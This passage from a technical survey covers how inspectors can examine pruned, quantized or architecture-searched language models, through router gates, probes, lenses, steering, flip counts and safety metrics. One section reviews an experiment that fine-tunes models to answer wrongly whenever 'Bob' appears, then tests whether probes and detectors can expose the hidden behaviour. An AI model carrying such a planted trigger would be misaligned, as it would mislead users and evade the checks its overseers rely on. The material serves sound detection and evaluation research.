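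$$S_t q_t = \sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \beta_i\,k_i^{\top}\Big[\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}\big(I-\beta_j k_j k_j^{\top}\big)\Big]q_t,$$

with the factors in order of $j$. The number $a_{t,i}$ is how much of token $i$'s value reaches position $t$. Unlike attention weights, these numbers can be negative and needn't add up to one. They also depend on every token in between, so a value near zero can mean either that the query didn't match token $i$ or that a later token overwrote it.

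Activation patching doesn't require attention or identical layers, but learned gates can make it understate what a component does. If a path outputs 10 on the intact prompt and 1 on the scrambled one, and its gate is 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, the gated output is 9 in the intact run and 0.1 in the scrambled run. Copying only the path's output into the scrambled run raises the gated output to 1, and copying only the gate's value raises it to 0.9. Each restores about a tenth of the difference between the runs, so an inspector who patched them one at a time might dismiss both. Parallel paths cause a similar problem for ablation, because disabling one of two paths that carry the same information has little effect.

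### Reading the router in PathGateFusionNet

PathGateFusionNet, one of ASI-Arch's five finalists, has both gates and parallel paths. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, the first version of the ASI-Arch paper, describe its router as working in two stages. The first stage divides the output between a direct copy of the input and a pool of contextual paths. The second divides the pool among a short-range path, a long-range path and DeltaNet's memory. Leaving out some extra parts, this amounts to

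$$y_t = c_t\,o_t^{\text{copy}} + (1-c_t)\big[p_t^{\text{short}}o_t^{\text{short}} + p_t^{\text{long}}o_t^{\text{long}} + p_t^{\text{delta}}o_t^{\text{delta}}\big],$$

where the three $p_t$ add up to one. The extra parts are a small residual connection that is always on and a gate on each head's output.

An inspector should start from the code, because neither the class name nor the configuration file identifies an architecture produced by ASI-Arch. Its prompts require every design to keep the class name "DeltaNet" and to put new settings in the code's defaults, since the configuration file doesn't change.

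The router weights are easy to record for each token and layer, and they may well follow a pattern. Thilak, Ramapuram and Jaitly found in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* that tokens in mixture-of-experts models use only a small fraction of the possible routes through the experts, and that these routes correspond to linguistic function. An inspector could run a few thousand sentences through PathGateFusionNet and check whether, for example, names and punctuation get different weights.

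The weights are harder to interpret. A path with weight 0.1 and an output of size 50 contributes 5, while a path with weight 0.6 and an output of size 2 contributes 1.2, so the inspector needs to multiply each path's weight by its output size. The paths' names are also unreliable as descriptions of what the paths do. DeltaNet's sum includes the current token (the term $i=t$), so the memory path can copy the input even when $c_t$ is zero. If the long-range path is a convolution, as in some other ASI-Arch designs, its window probably covers the short-range path's window too.

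The other four finalists have gates that spoil a simple reading in different ways.

| Design | Gate | Problem for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| ContentSharpRouter | softmax with a learned temperature for each head | the same preference can look decisive in one head and hesitant in another |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | a separate sigmoid gate for each path | the weights aren't shares of a total |
| HierGateNet | a learned minimum for each path | a low weight may just be the minimum |
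| AdaMultiPathGateNet | a small minimum, plus a training penalty that discourages uneven weights | even weights may come from the penalty |

Even a correct reading of the router shows only which path a token's information took. It doesn't show what the memory $S_t$ holds, why the router selected that path, or how later layers use the result. Answering those questions requires probes, patching or SAEs, so it matters whether these methods still work without attention.

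### Tests on Mamba and RWKV

Mamba and RWKV are language models that carry a fixed-size state from token to token and have no attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three transformer interpretability tools on these models and found that the tools mostly worked without modification.

The most useful of these experiments for an inspector tested models with planted behaviour. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned eleven copies of Mamba 2.8B, one per task, to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They did the same with BTLM-3B, a transformer with the same pretraining data. They trained linear probes to find the correct answer in the activations on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then applied the probes to hard questions with "Bob". The score is the probability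 that a probe ranks a true item above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. Logistic-regression probes averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. Simpler probes, based on the difference between average activations, scored 0.78 and 0.75.

Mamba's advantage looks weaker in the detailed results. About half of the gap for logistic regression comes from one task, multiplication, where the probe scored 0.83 on Mamba and 0.48 on the transformer. In the summary table, a probe trained on pairs of contrasting answers also scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.52 on the transformer, but the 0.52 looks like a copying error because the transformer's eleven task scores for that probe average 0.71. The safest conclusion is that probes work about equally well on both models.

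The probes also failed on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On modular arithmetic, they were near chance for both models, but the models scored only 0.59 on the hard Alice questions, so there was little knowledge to find. On squaring, the models scored about 0.77, but the probes were still near chance. Either the probes missed the answer or the models didn't compute it when "Bob" was in the prompt.

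Paulo and colleagues also built a detector for when the model had switched to its Bob behaviour. It flagged activations unlike those on easy Alice questions, and it did slightly worse on Mamba (0.79 against 0.84 with logistic regression).

The tuned lens gave better predictions at deeper layers in Mamba and RWKV, as it does in transformers. But in Mamba's early layers, both lenses mostly return the input token. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so an early $h_\ell$ still decodes to the input token. An inspector who didn't know this might think the model was about to repeat that token.

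The third tool was steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. The vector is the average difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and on answers that don't. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and steering had almost no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy. These figures come from the best layer for each setting, so they overstate the effect at a typical layer. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also worked, but steering both the state and the residual stream had only slightly more effect than steering one. Activations differed so much in size between models that vectors of the same length had different effects. A network with mixed layer types could well have the same problem from one layer to the next.

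*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) looks for a circuit, which Paulo and colleagues did not do. It uses a task whose circuit researchers had already traced in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary".

Paulo and colleagues also left hybrids out of the three tests, excluding StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model, because some of its layers have attention. Lenses and probes will probably carry over to hybrids, since they read the residual stream and not the inside of a layer. An SAE can also be trained on any layer's activations, but one trained only on the residual stream doesn't directly cover what a recurrent layer keeps in its state. The safest approach is to repeat the Alice and Bob experiment on the searched architecture. If a probe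 can't find a behaviour that the inspector planted, its failure to find anything in the real model is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

### Why a design scores well

Some methods described as interpretable architecture search explain which designs tend to score well, rather than how a searched network functions. In *Disentangled Neural Architecture Search*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to compress a description of an architecture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the description from it. The training encourages each number to control one feature of the design. When they varied the 24th number from −0.4 to 0.4 and held the rest fixed, only the operation in the third layer changed. Another controlled how many layers there were.

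Zheng and colleagues plotted four of these numbers against accuracy on NASBench-101, a collection of 423,624 small image networks with known scores, and three were clearly related to accuracy. Their search then sampled more heavily around the values of the three best designs so far. It reached 94.21% accuracy with less than a thirteenth of the baselines' computation. This is good evidence that the numbers help the search, but with only three designs guiding it, luck could easily influence where it samples.

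AutoBuild, which Mills, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Building Optimal Neural Architectures using Interpretable Knowledge*, introduced, gives each module an importance score. It trains a graph neural network to predict an architecture's accuracy $y$ from a graph of its layers, with the loss

$$\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{m=0}^{M}\Big(1-\rho\big(y,\lVert g^m\rVert_1\big)\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation across architectures, and $g^m$ is the average of the vectors that the network assigns to the modules. Each vector also reflects the module's neighbours up to $m$ steps away. To make $\lVert g^m\rVert_1$ larger for better architectures, the network has to assign larger vectors to the modules that appear in them, so the size of a module's vector is used as its score.

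AutoBuild needs relatively few scored architectures: 3,000 for image classification, in spaces with over $10^{19}$ possibilities, and 68 for variants of the image generator Stable Diffusion. But the only labels are scores for whole architectures, so a module can be rated highly because of the other modules it appears with. If a supernetwork with shared weights supplied those scores, its ranking errors would carry over to the module ratings. Mills and colleagues can also train AutoBuild on speed, or on a mix of speed and accuracy, so a module rated as important may simply be fast.

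NAS-BOWL fits a Bayesian model that predicts the accuracy of untried designs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It compares designs using Weisfeiler–Lehman kernels, which label every node in a graph with its operation, repeatedly extend each label with those of the node's neighbours, and count how many labels two graphs share. Each label describes a small pattern of connected operations, so engineers can inspect the patterns associated with high accuracy. According to Mills and colleagues, the kernel doesn't scale well to deep graphs, so NAS-BOWL mostly works on small cells.

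None of these explanations would help with the Alice and Bob models. All eleven copies of Mamba have the same architecture, so any method based only on architecture must produce the same description for all eleven, although each was trained to make different mistakes. An inspector can use importance scores to learn why a search selected a module, but has to examine the trained weights to learn what the module does.

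### The agent's stated reasons

Searches run by language models also produce explanations in prose. In ASI-Arch, the agent that writes the code for a design also writes a "motivation" that explains what it changed and why. For PathGateFusionNet, the stated aim was to resolve a trade-off between local and global reasoning. The agent writes the motivation before the model is trained, so it is a hypothesis rather than a report of what the model learned. It is useful mainly for choosing which parts of the code to test.

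The stated motivation also may not describe the design accurately. ASI-Arch compares each new motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects proposals that seem to be variations, so a proposal passes only if its motivation sounds new. Other agents may then edit the code to fix errors. They are told to preserve the original idea, but an inspector should still compare the motivation with the final code.

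Good scores don't confirm the stated motivation for a design. PathGateFusionNet divides a fixed budget among its paths, while FusionGatedFIRNet was motivated by the idea that dividing a fixed budget is the problem. Both did better than DeltaNet at predicting the last word of a passage in the LAMBADA test, with perplexities of 37.40 and 33.44 against 42.08. Both designs also add paths alongside DeltaNet's memory, and the extra paths might explain the gains regardless of how the gates work.

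In ASI-Arch, an agent compares each design with its parent and siblings, which Liu and colleagues intend as a rough equivalent of an ablation study. But ASI-Arch prompts for bold changes rather than tweaks, so a design may differ from its parent in several ways. When it does, the agent can only guess from the results which change mattered.

Proper ablations could test the motivation for PathGateFusionNet directly. The easiest is to fix the router's weights at their averages in the trained model. If the loss hardly changes, choosing a path token by token matters little. Next, the inspector can replace each path's output with its average, one path at a time and then in pairs. If the motivation is right, replacing the short-range path's output should mainly hurt predictions that depend on the last few words, and replacing the memory's output should mainly hurt recall of names from much earlier.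 If both replacements hurt both tasks equally, the paths don't have the separate roles the agent described.

Neither test can show that the two-stage router is why the design scores well, because the rest of the trained network has adapted to it and almost any change will do some harm. Showing this requires training a version with a single softmax over all four paths and the same number of parameters, using several random seeds for each version. If the simpler version scores as well, the extra paths may still be worth having, but the agent was wrong about the hierarchy.

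## Counting which answers changed after compression

Pruning and distillation start from an existing model, so an inspector can give the parent and the derived model the same questions and see which answers changed. A drop in the average score reflects only a small part of these changes, because answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong.

### Making the comparison

Both models need the same prompts, decoding settings and scoring code. The inspector saves each model's score for every item and sorts the items into four groups: both models right, both wrong, losses (only the parent is right) and gains (only the derived model is right). Losses and gains together are called flips. The inspector should separately count answers that the scoring code can't parse, since a badly damaged model may produce many of them.

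Suppose the parent gets 800 of 1,000 items right and the derived model gets 790.

| | Derived model right | Derived model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 740 | 60 |
| Parent wrong | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy has fallen by one point. McNemar's test checks whether a drop like this could be chance, using only the items on which the models differ. If the two models are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the test statistic is

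$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-50)^2}{110} \approx 0.91,$$

well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact one-sided version, which asks how often 110 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 60 heads. That happens about 20% of the time, so this version finds no significant drop either.

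But 110 answers, 11% of the test, flipped between right and wrong. The result also doesn't show that accuracy held up, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about three. At this flip rate, detecting a true one-point drop 80% of the time would take roughly 6,800 items.

Pairing the results makes the test much more sensitive. The standard error of the difference is 1.05 points with pairing, but would be 1.8 points if the two scores were treated as independent. In one of Kübler and colleagues' examples, a partly quantized Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79% in accuracy, and the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. They also suggest dropping items that are unlikely to flip, since those add evaluation work without helping the test. That is good advice for detecting a drop in accuracy, but an inspector may want to keep the items the parent answers confidently,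 because a flip on one of those is more worrying.

### How often the parent disagrees with itself

Some flips would happen even without compression. Computers round after every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and the order of additions can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the batch. A tiny difference can change one token and then everything that follows it, even when the model always picks its most probable token. Kübler and colleagues cite measurements in which such effects changed reasoning models' accuracy by up to 9%.

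The baseline is therefore a second run of each model, with any variation in batch size and hardware that the model will meet in use. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that the parent and the derived model get item $i$ right on a random run. If $F_{PD}$ is the expected flip rate between the two models, and $F_{PP}$ and $F_{DD}$ are the rates between two independent runs of the same model, then

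$$F_{PD} - \tfrac12\,(F_{PP}+F_{DD}) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-q_i)^2.$$

The right-hand side is zero only if compression left every probability unchanged. If two runs of the parent in the example differed on 40 items, and two runs of the derived model differed on 50, ordinary variation between runs would account for about 45 of the 110 flips but not the other 65.

The rate at which a separately trained model of the same type disagrees with the parent is a useful upper reference point. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) found in *Lost in Pruning* that pruned image classifiers behaved more like their parent than a separately trained network did. If a derived model disagrees with its parent as often as a separately trained model of similar accuracy does, the inspector might as well treat it as a new model.

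### Breaking down the flips

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 items are about one group of people, and they contain 30 of the losses but only 5 of the gains. Accuracy on that group has fallen by 25 points, while the other 900 items have a net gain of 15 correct answers. McNemar's statistic for the group is 17.9, which is highly significant. The inspector should choose the groups before looking at the results, or correct for the number tested, because about one in twenty unaffected groups will appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

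Breaking flips down by difficulty requires a difficulty rating from outside the run being compared, such as human ratings or a separate run of the parent. If "easy" instead means that the parent got the item right in that run, every flip among the easy items is a loss and every flip among the hard ones is a gain.

### Flips behind a steady score

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a measure of compression damage in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Most of their tests were on quantized models. An 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ had exactly the same accuracy as the original on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, but 12.4% of its answers flipped. They also pruned Llama 2 13B with Wanda and, separately, by deleting its last layers. With both methods, flips on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose steadily as they pruned more, while accuracy barely changed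 at first.

Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur without compression. This seriously weakens the GSM8K figure, since rounding errors can change the answer at many points in a long written solution. It matters less for the multiple-choice results. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, one very mild form of quantization flipped only 0.3% to 1.4% of MMLU answers, so ordinary variation can't explain the 4% to 14% that most of the harsher forms flipped.

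Gains nearly match losses, even though each question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this using the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 on MMLU questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. Quantizing it to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Judging by their accuracy and flip figures, about half of the changed wrong answers became right. Such a gain usually means that the model already gave two options similar probabilities, so it is poor evidence of a new ability.

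### Which images pruned networks get wrong

Researchers first studied individual changed answers in image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and 30 unpruned ones. They called an image a pruning-identified exemplar (PIE) if the pruned networks' most common prediction for it differed from that of the unpruned networks. Finding PIEs requires no labels, but it requires a group of pruned models and a group of unpruned ones, and an inspector usually has only one parent and one derived model.

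Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 76.7% to 72.6%, and about 10% of the test images were PIEs. Accuracy on 637 of the classes changed by significantly more or less than the overall average, and the average loss was larger than the average gain.

The results for light pruning are much weaker. Removing 30% of the weights produced 1,819 PIEs, but storing the weights as 16-bit numbers produced 2,019. That rounding barely changes a network, so around 2,000 may be the number of images on which any two sets of 30 networks would disagree. The class results look similar. A 5% test on 1,000 classes should flag about 50 by chance, and it flagged 68 at 30% pruning and 58 for 16-bit storage. Comparing a second set of 30 unpruned networks with the first would show how many of these differences arise without compression.

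Heavy pruning also did more damage on degraded images. On photographs with impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels), 90% pruning reduced accuracy from 42.2% to 25.3%, a much bigger drop than on clean photographs. Liebenwein and colleagues found the same weakness in networks that had kept their accuracy on ordinary test images. The comparison therefore has to include messy inputs if users will send them to the model.

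The follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), compared error rates across groups of people, using networks that had to tell from celebrity photographs whether someone was blond. Removing 95% of the weights raised the error rate by 8% to 49% in relative terms, depending on the subgroup. The 49% increase was in a subgroup with an initial error rate of only 2.5%, so it amounted to about 1.2 percentage points. That is still a disparity, but the relative figure makes it sound far larger.

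### Disagreements between pruned text classifiers

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the PIE experiment on text. They pruned BERT, an early transformer, and BiLSTM, a recurrent network, using eight methods and removing 20%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% of the weights. They trained 30 copies for every combination of settings, on tasks such as classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

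On the sentence task, the method that generally preserved accuracy best turned 3% of test items into PIEs when BERT was pruned by 20%, 5% at 50%, 13% at 90% and 28% at 99%. For BiLSTM, the share stayed at 5% or 6% from 20% to 90% pruning, so much of that disagreement probably comes from retraining rather than pruning. Some cruder methods turned 66% of items into PIEs at the highest pruning levels. On a task with three balanced classes, a model that gives every question the same answer would disagree with the unpruned model about that often, so these models had probably collapsed to a single answer rather than lost particular abilities.

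Accuracy fell much further on PIEs than on the test set as a whole, which Tropeano and colleagues treat as evidence that pruning hurts the items that matter most. Some of this gap follows from the definition of PIEs, which are the items on which the models disagree. A fairer method would use half of the trained copies to identify the PIEs and the other half to measure accuracy on them.

### Changes in bias under pruning

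Flips can also involve stereotyping rather than factual errors. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) counted such flips with BBQ, a test whose ambiguous questions ask which of two people did something when the passage doesn't say. The correct answer is "unknown", and one of the wrong answers fits a stereotype. They pruned three models randomly, by magnitude and with Wanda, removing 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights, and asked each version 12,148 questions five times.

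The table gives their results for Wanda. For some items, the parent gave no stereotyped answer in any of five runs. "Newly stereotyped" is the percentage of those items for which the pruned model gave at least one stereotyped answer in five runs.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers, parent | 6.5% | 28.2% | 14.9% |
| Stereotyped answers, 50% pruned | 6.5% | 51.9% | 14.4% |
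| Stereotyped answers, 70% pruned | 33.2% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| Rise in perplexity, 50% pruned | 46.5% | 3.5% | 27.6% |
| Newly stereotyped, 10% pruned | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Newly stereotyped, 50% pruned | 1.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% |
| Newly stereotyped, 70% pruned | 58.8% | 55.0% | 47.8% |

At 50% pruning, Mistral's perplexity hardly changed, so the usual check would have passed the model. But it gave stereotyped answers more than half the time, while guessing among the three options would produce them a third of the time. Ordinary variation can't explain this, because fewer than 1% of the clean items changed at 10% pruning.

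Rath and Maliakkal conclude that better pruning methods are more dangerous, since Wanda keeps a model fluent while making it more biased. Their results at 50% support this for only one of the three models. Gemma's overall rate didn't change, and Phi gave many more stereotyped answers with magnitude pruning (32% to 35% in every category) than with Wanda (9% to 22%).

After 70% pruning, Gemma chose the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time, "unknown" 33.7% and the remaining option 33.1%, about what random guessing would produce. When the three parent models named a person, 71% to 92% of their choices fitted the stereotype, compared with 50% to 55% after 70% pruning. So heavy pruning mostly destroyed the models' tendency to answer "unknown" rather than strengthening a preference for stereotypes. The change is still harmful, but it may need a different remedy.

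The "newly stereotyped" figures also exaggerate the change. An item counts if at least one of its five answers is stereotyped, and a model that guessed would meet that threshold on 87% of items. The count starts from items with no stereotyped answers, so it can only go up. Rath and Maliakkal compare their 47% to 59% with Hua, Lotfi and Chen's finding that quantization switched up to 21% of responses between biased and unbiased, but that study counted changes in both directions.

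### Why some items suffer more

There are reasons to expect more damage on rare, long and uncertain items, though the evidence for them differs a lot.

A method like Wanda is designed to keep the total error on its calibration data small. If a kind of input makes up a share $\pi_k$ of that data and pruning causes an average error $e_k$ on it, the total is $\sum_k \pi_k e_k$. An input type that makes up 0.1% of the calibration text therefore counts for very little, and the method can accept a larger error on it in exchange for a slight improvement elsewhere. (The same reasoning suggests that rare SAE features might suffer, but that needs a separate test.) Rath and Maliakkal apply similar reasoning to bias, suggesting that Wanda removes the weights that help a model express uncertainty because those weights may do little on general web text. This can't fully explain the damage, because magnitude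 pruning uses no calibration data and damaged Phi more. A direct test would add ambiguous questions to the calibration text and prune again.

An item can also be rare in the training data. Hooker and colleagues found that PIEs in the celebrity photographs disproportionately had under-represented attributes. But Tropeano and colleagues found PIEs in both rare and common classes, roughly in proportion to class size except in the most common classes. So rarity may matter for some groups, but an inspector who checked only rare classes would miss most of the changes.

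The evidence that longer inputs make answers more likely to change is weak. PIEs in the sentence task were at most about 2% longer than average and 3% harder to read. Long outputs are more plausibly a problem. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing the answer, a 500-token output has a 39% chance of changing it. Dutta and colleagues' results fit this. 8-bit quantization flipped 14% of Llama 2 70B's answers on GSM8K, but only 2% on TriviaQA, which needs only short answers. However, GSM8K is also much harder for the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

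Uncertainty is the best-supported explanation for which answers change. If compression adds noise with standard deviation $s$ to the gap $m$ between a model's top two options, the chance that they swap is $\Phi(-m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 31% for a gap of half a standard deviation and 2% for a gap of two. Dutta and colleagues found that answers with small margins changed more often. According to Rath and Maliakkal, Hua and colleagues found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change. Rath and Maliakkal also cite *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) for a link between uncertain outputs and bias in very heavily pruned networks. Tropeano and colleagues found that PIEs were concentrated among training items with large prediction errors early in training. They call these items influential, but early prediction error is also a fairly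 direct measure of difficulty.

Noise on close calls should produce similar numbers of losses and gains among equally uncertain items, so it can't easily explain a group with only losses.

Noise alone also explains Mistral's results poorly. Of the items with no stereotyped answer in five runs of the parent, 41% had at least one after 50% pruning. The parent wasn't necessarily confident on those items, since an item with a 10% chance of a stereotyped answer would have none in five runs 59% of the time. But so many changes suggest a shift in one direction as well as noise.

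An inspector can separate the effect of the parent's uncertainty from that of an item's rarity or length by grouping items by the parent's margin and comparing losses with gains within each group. If rare or long items still have more losses than others with the same margin, uncertainty doesn't explain the difference.

### When a flip is harmless

A flip means little if the parent's own answer to that item changes from run to run, or if the item has no clear right answer. For example, a network has lost nothing if it switches from "paddle" to "canoe" on a photograph of both. Items without a clear right answer are common among those that change. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 ImageNet images without knowing which were PIEs. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the other images, and 59% of the PIEs showed several objects, compared with 40% of the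 others.

Other flips come from the scoring, for example when the derived model writes "twelve" and the scoring code expects "12". These flips don't matter to a human reader, but they do matter when software has to parse the answer.

Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that even real flips may not matter if the model's job closely resembles the test and only the total number of correct answers is important. A shop that sorts a million product photographs, for example, can accept 50 new errors in exchange for 50 corrections. But someone whose benefit claim the model now wrongly rejects is not helped by a correction to another person's claim, and equal numbers of errors and corrections do not justify the change if the errors fall mainly on one group.

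Reading the flips is often the quickest way to tell. The worked example has only 60 losses. The ones to read first are those the parent got right in every run by a wide margin, because noise is least likely to explain them.

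## Choosing which evaluations to repeat

Good scores on standard benchmarks don't make other tests unnecessary. Counting flips reveals changes only on the tests an evaluator runs, and developers of compression methods mostly measure perplexity and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. A derived model can do well on both and still lose much of its reasoning ability or refuse fewer harmful requests. Which abilities suffer depends on the procedure, the parent model and the data.

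### What knowledge tests miss

The broadest comparison is UniComp, in which von Rad and colleagues applied seven compression methods and tested the results on over 40 datasets. For each category of ability they averaged retention over the category's $N$ tests:

$$S = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i^{\text{derived}}}{s_i^{\text{parent}}}.$$

The table gives rounded retention for the Wanda-pruned Llama 3.1 8B from the first section and for five other derived models. Low-Rank Clone shrinks a model gradually while distilling it from the original, and AWQ is a 4-bit quantization method.

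| Derived model | Knowledge | Multilingual and bias | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda, 50% | 84 | 68 | 40 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT, 50% | 86 | 74 | 48 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda, two in every four | 61 | 52 | 31 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | 100 | 96 | 87 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Wanda, 50% | 90 | 93 | 79 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 94 | 57 | 91 |

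Retention, the pruned model's score divided by its parent's, can be high even when the pruned model does no better than guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the Wanda-pruned Llama scored 23.3%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The parent scored 33.3%, so retention was 70%. On the other two reasoning tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, retention was only about 25%.

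An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the guessing score $g$ from both models:

$$\frac{s^{\text{derived}}-g}{s^{\text{parent}}-g}.$$

On MMLU, the pruned model's retention then drops from 66% to 43%. Average retention drops from 84% to about 72% over all five knowledge tests, and from 40% to about 17% over the reasoning tests, counting GPQA-Diamond as zero. Pruning still hurt reasoning more than knowledge, but it did more damage to knowledge than the headline figure suggests.

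The knowledge tests also let the model choose from a list of answers, and pruning harms recall more when there is no list. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B factual questions without answer options. After Wanda removed half the weights, the model's English score fell from 38.6 to 20.4, and its German score fell from 27.0 to 6.0 even when Wanda used German calibration text. So a developer who only needs a model to recall facts should still test it on open questions.

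The averages also hide differences between tests. The pruned Qwen kept 79% of its reasoning performance on average, but its MATH-500 score fell from 75.6% to 42.6%. Some averages are imprecise. The instruction-following figure for the Wanda-pruned Llama comes from 300 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 94%.

### Safety, fairness and privacy after pruning

von Rad and colleagues also measured six kinds of reliability on 30 datasets. Across 17 derived models, truthfulness, robustness and ethics scores rose and fell with performance, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. Safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) showed no significant correlation, and they conclude that performance can't stand in for these three.

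That advice is sensible, but the correlations only weakly support it. With 17 models, an observed correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The three combined scores also have faults, which show up when the scores are compared with some of the individual results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Parent | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, two in four | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
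| Safety retention | 100 | 101 | 101 | 96 | 98 |
| Refuses misuse (%) | 87 | 78 | 80 | 60 | 87 |
| Fairness retention | 100 | 85 | 71 | 94 | 68 |
| CrowS-Pairs stereotyping (lower is better) | 4.6 | 26.4 | 13.8 | 53.5 | 2.9 |
| Privacy retention | 100 | 95 | 82 | 87 | 96 |
| Handles private requests properly, no reminder (%) | 65 | 58 | 32 | 27 | 59 |

**Safety.** The safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), refusal of plainly harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. A nine-point fall in refusals of plainly harmful requests is therefore not visible in Wanda's score of 101.

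The jailbreak results look unreliable. Of the 19 published scores, 13 also appear among the misuse refusal scores, identical to the second decimal, which suggests a copying error. The automatic judge also agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 jailbreak responses, but on all 13 for misuse. Misuse refusal on its own has a rank correlation of about 0.83 with performance over the same 17 models. So this part of safety fell along with general performance, although knowledge scores alone would have predicted it poorly, especially for the two Minitron models.

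**Fairness.** The fairness score depends heavily on an income-prediction test that gives erratic results. The test's value for race was 97.3 for the parent, 0.1 after AWQ and 70.9 after SparseGPT removed two weights in every four. The results table marks lower values as better, but the average is calculated as if higher values were better. Without this test, AWQ's fairness retention would be about 97% instead of 68%.

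The stereotyping results are easier to interpret. Wanda raised Llama's CrowS-Pairs score from 4.6 to 26.4, which fits the rise in stereotyped answers that Rath and Maliakkal found in Mistral 7B. The same pruning left Qwen2.5 7B's score almost unchanged (0.2 against 0.4), so an evaluator can't assume that a result for one parent model holds for another.

Half of the privacy score comes from a test that tries to extract email addresses. The scoring averages the refusal rate with two disclosure rates, so disclosing more raises the score. Low-Rank Clone increased Qwen's rate of total disclosure from 3.5% to 8.0% and reduced proper handling of private requests from 66% to 36%, but its privacy retention was still 95%.

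Pruning Llama with SparseGPT halved the share of privacy-related requests it handled properly, but with an explicit reminder about privacy, the pruned model still handled all of them properly. It could still refuse, but did so less often without a reminder. The evaluator should test privacy both with the system prompt that users will get and without any reminder.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that privacy needs its own test. It tested 121 models on nine groups of safety, security and privacy tests. Privacy's correlations with the other eight groups averaged only 0.13 in absolute value, with safety alignment the exception at 0.38. These correlations compare models in general, so they don't directly show how a derived model differs from its parent.

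### Calibration data as a hidden objective

Wanda and SparseGPT are designed to preserve each layer's output on the calibration data, so that data is in effect part of their objective. Two models with the same parent, pruning method and percentage of weights removed can therefore have quite different abilities if they were pruned with different calibration data.

von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with questions from the training sets of GSM8K, MATH and ARC, a set of school science questions. They then removed half the weights with SparseGPT.

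| Parent and calibration text | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web text | 36.9 | 8.4 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning text | 55.0 | 12.0 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web text | 74.9 | 43.2 | 66.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning text | 80.1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.1 |

These are large gains for a change that adds no computation when the model runs. But the calibration questions came from the same sources as GSM8K and MATH-500, so some of the gain may be specific to those kinds of questions. GPQA-Diamond was the only reasoning test from another source, and all four pruned models scored close to chance on it, so it can't show whether the gains extend to other kinds of questions. To find out, an evaluator needs a reasoning test from a source that wasn't used for calibration, and on which the parent scores well above chance.

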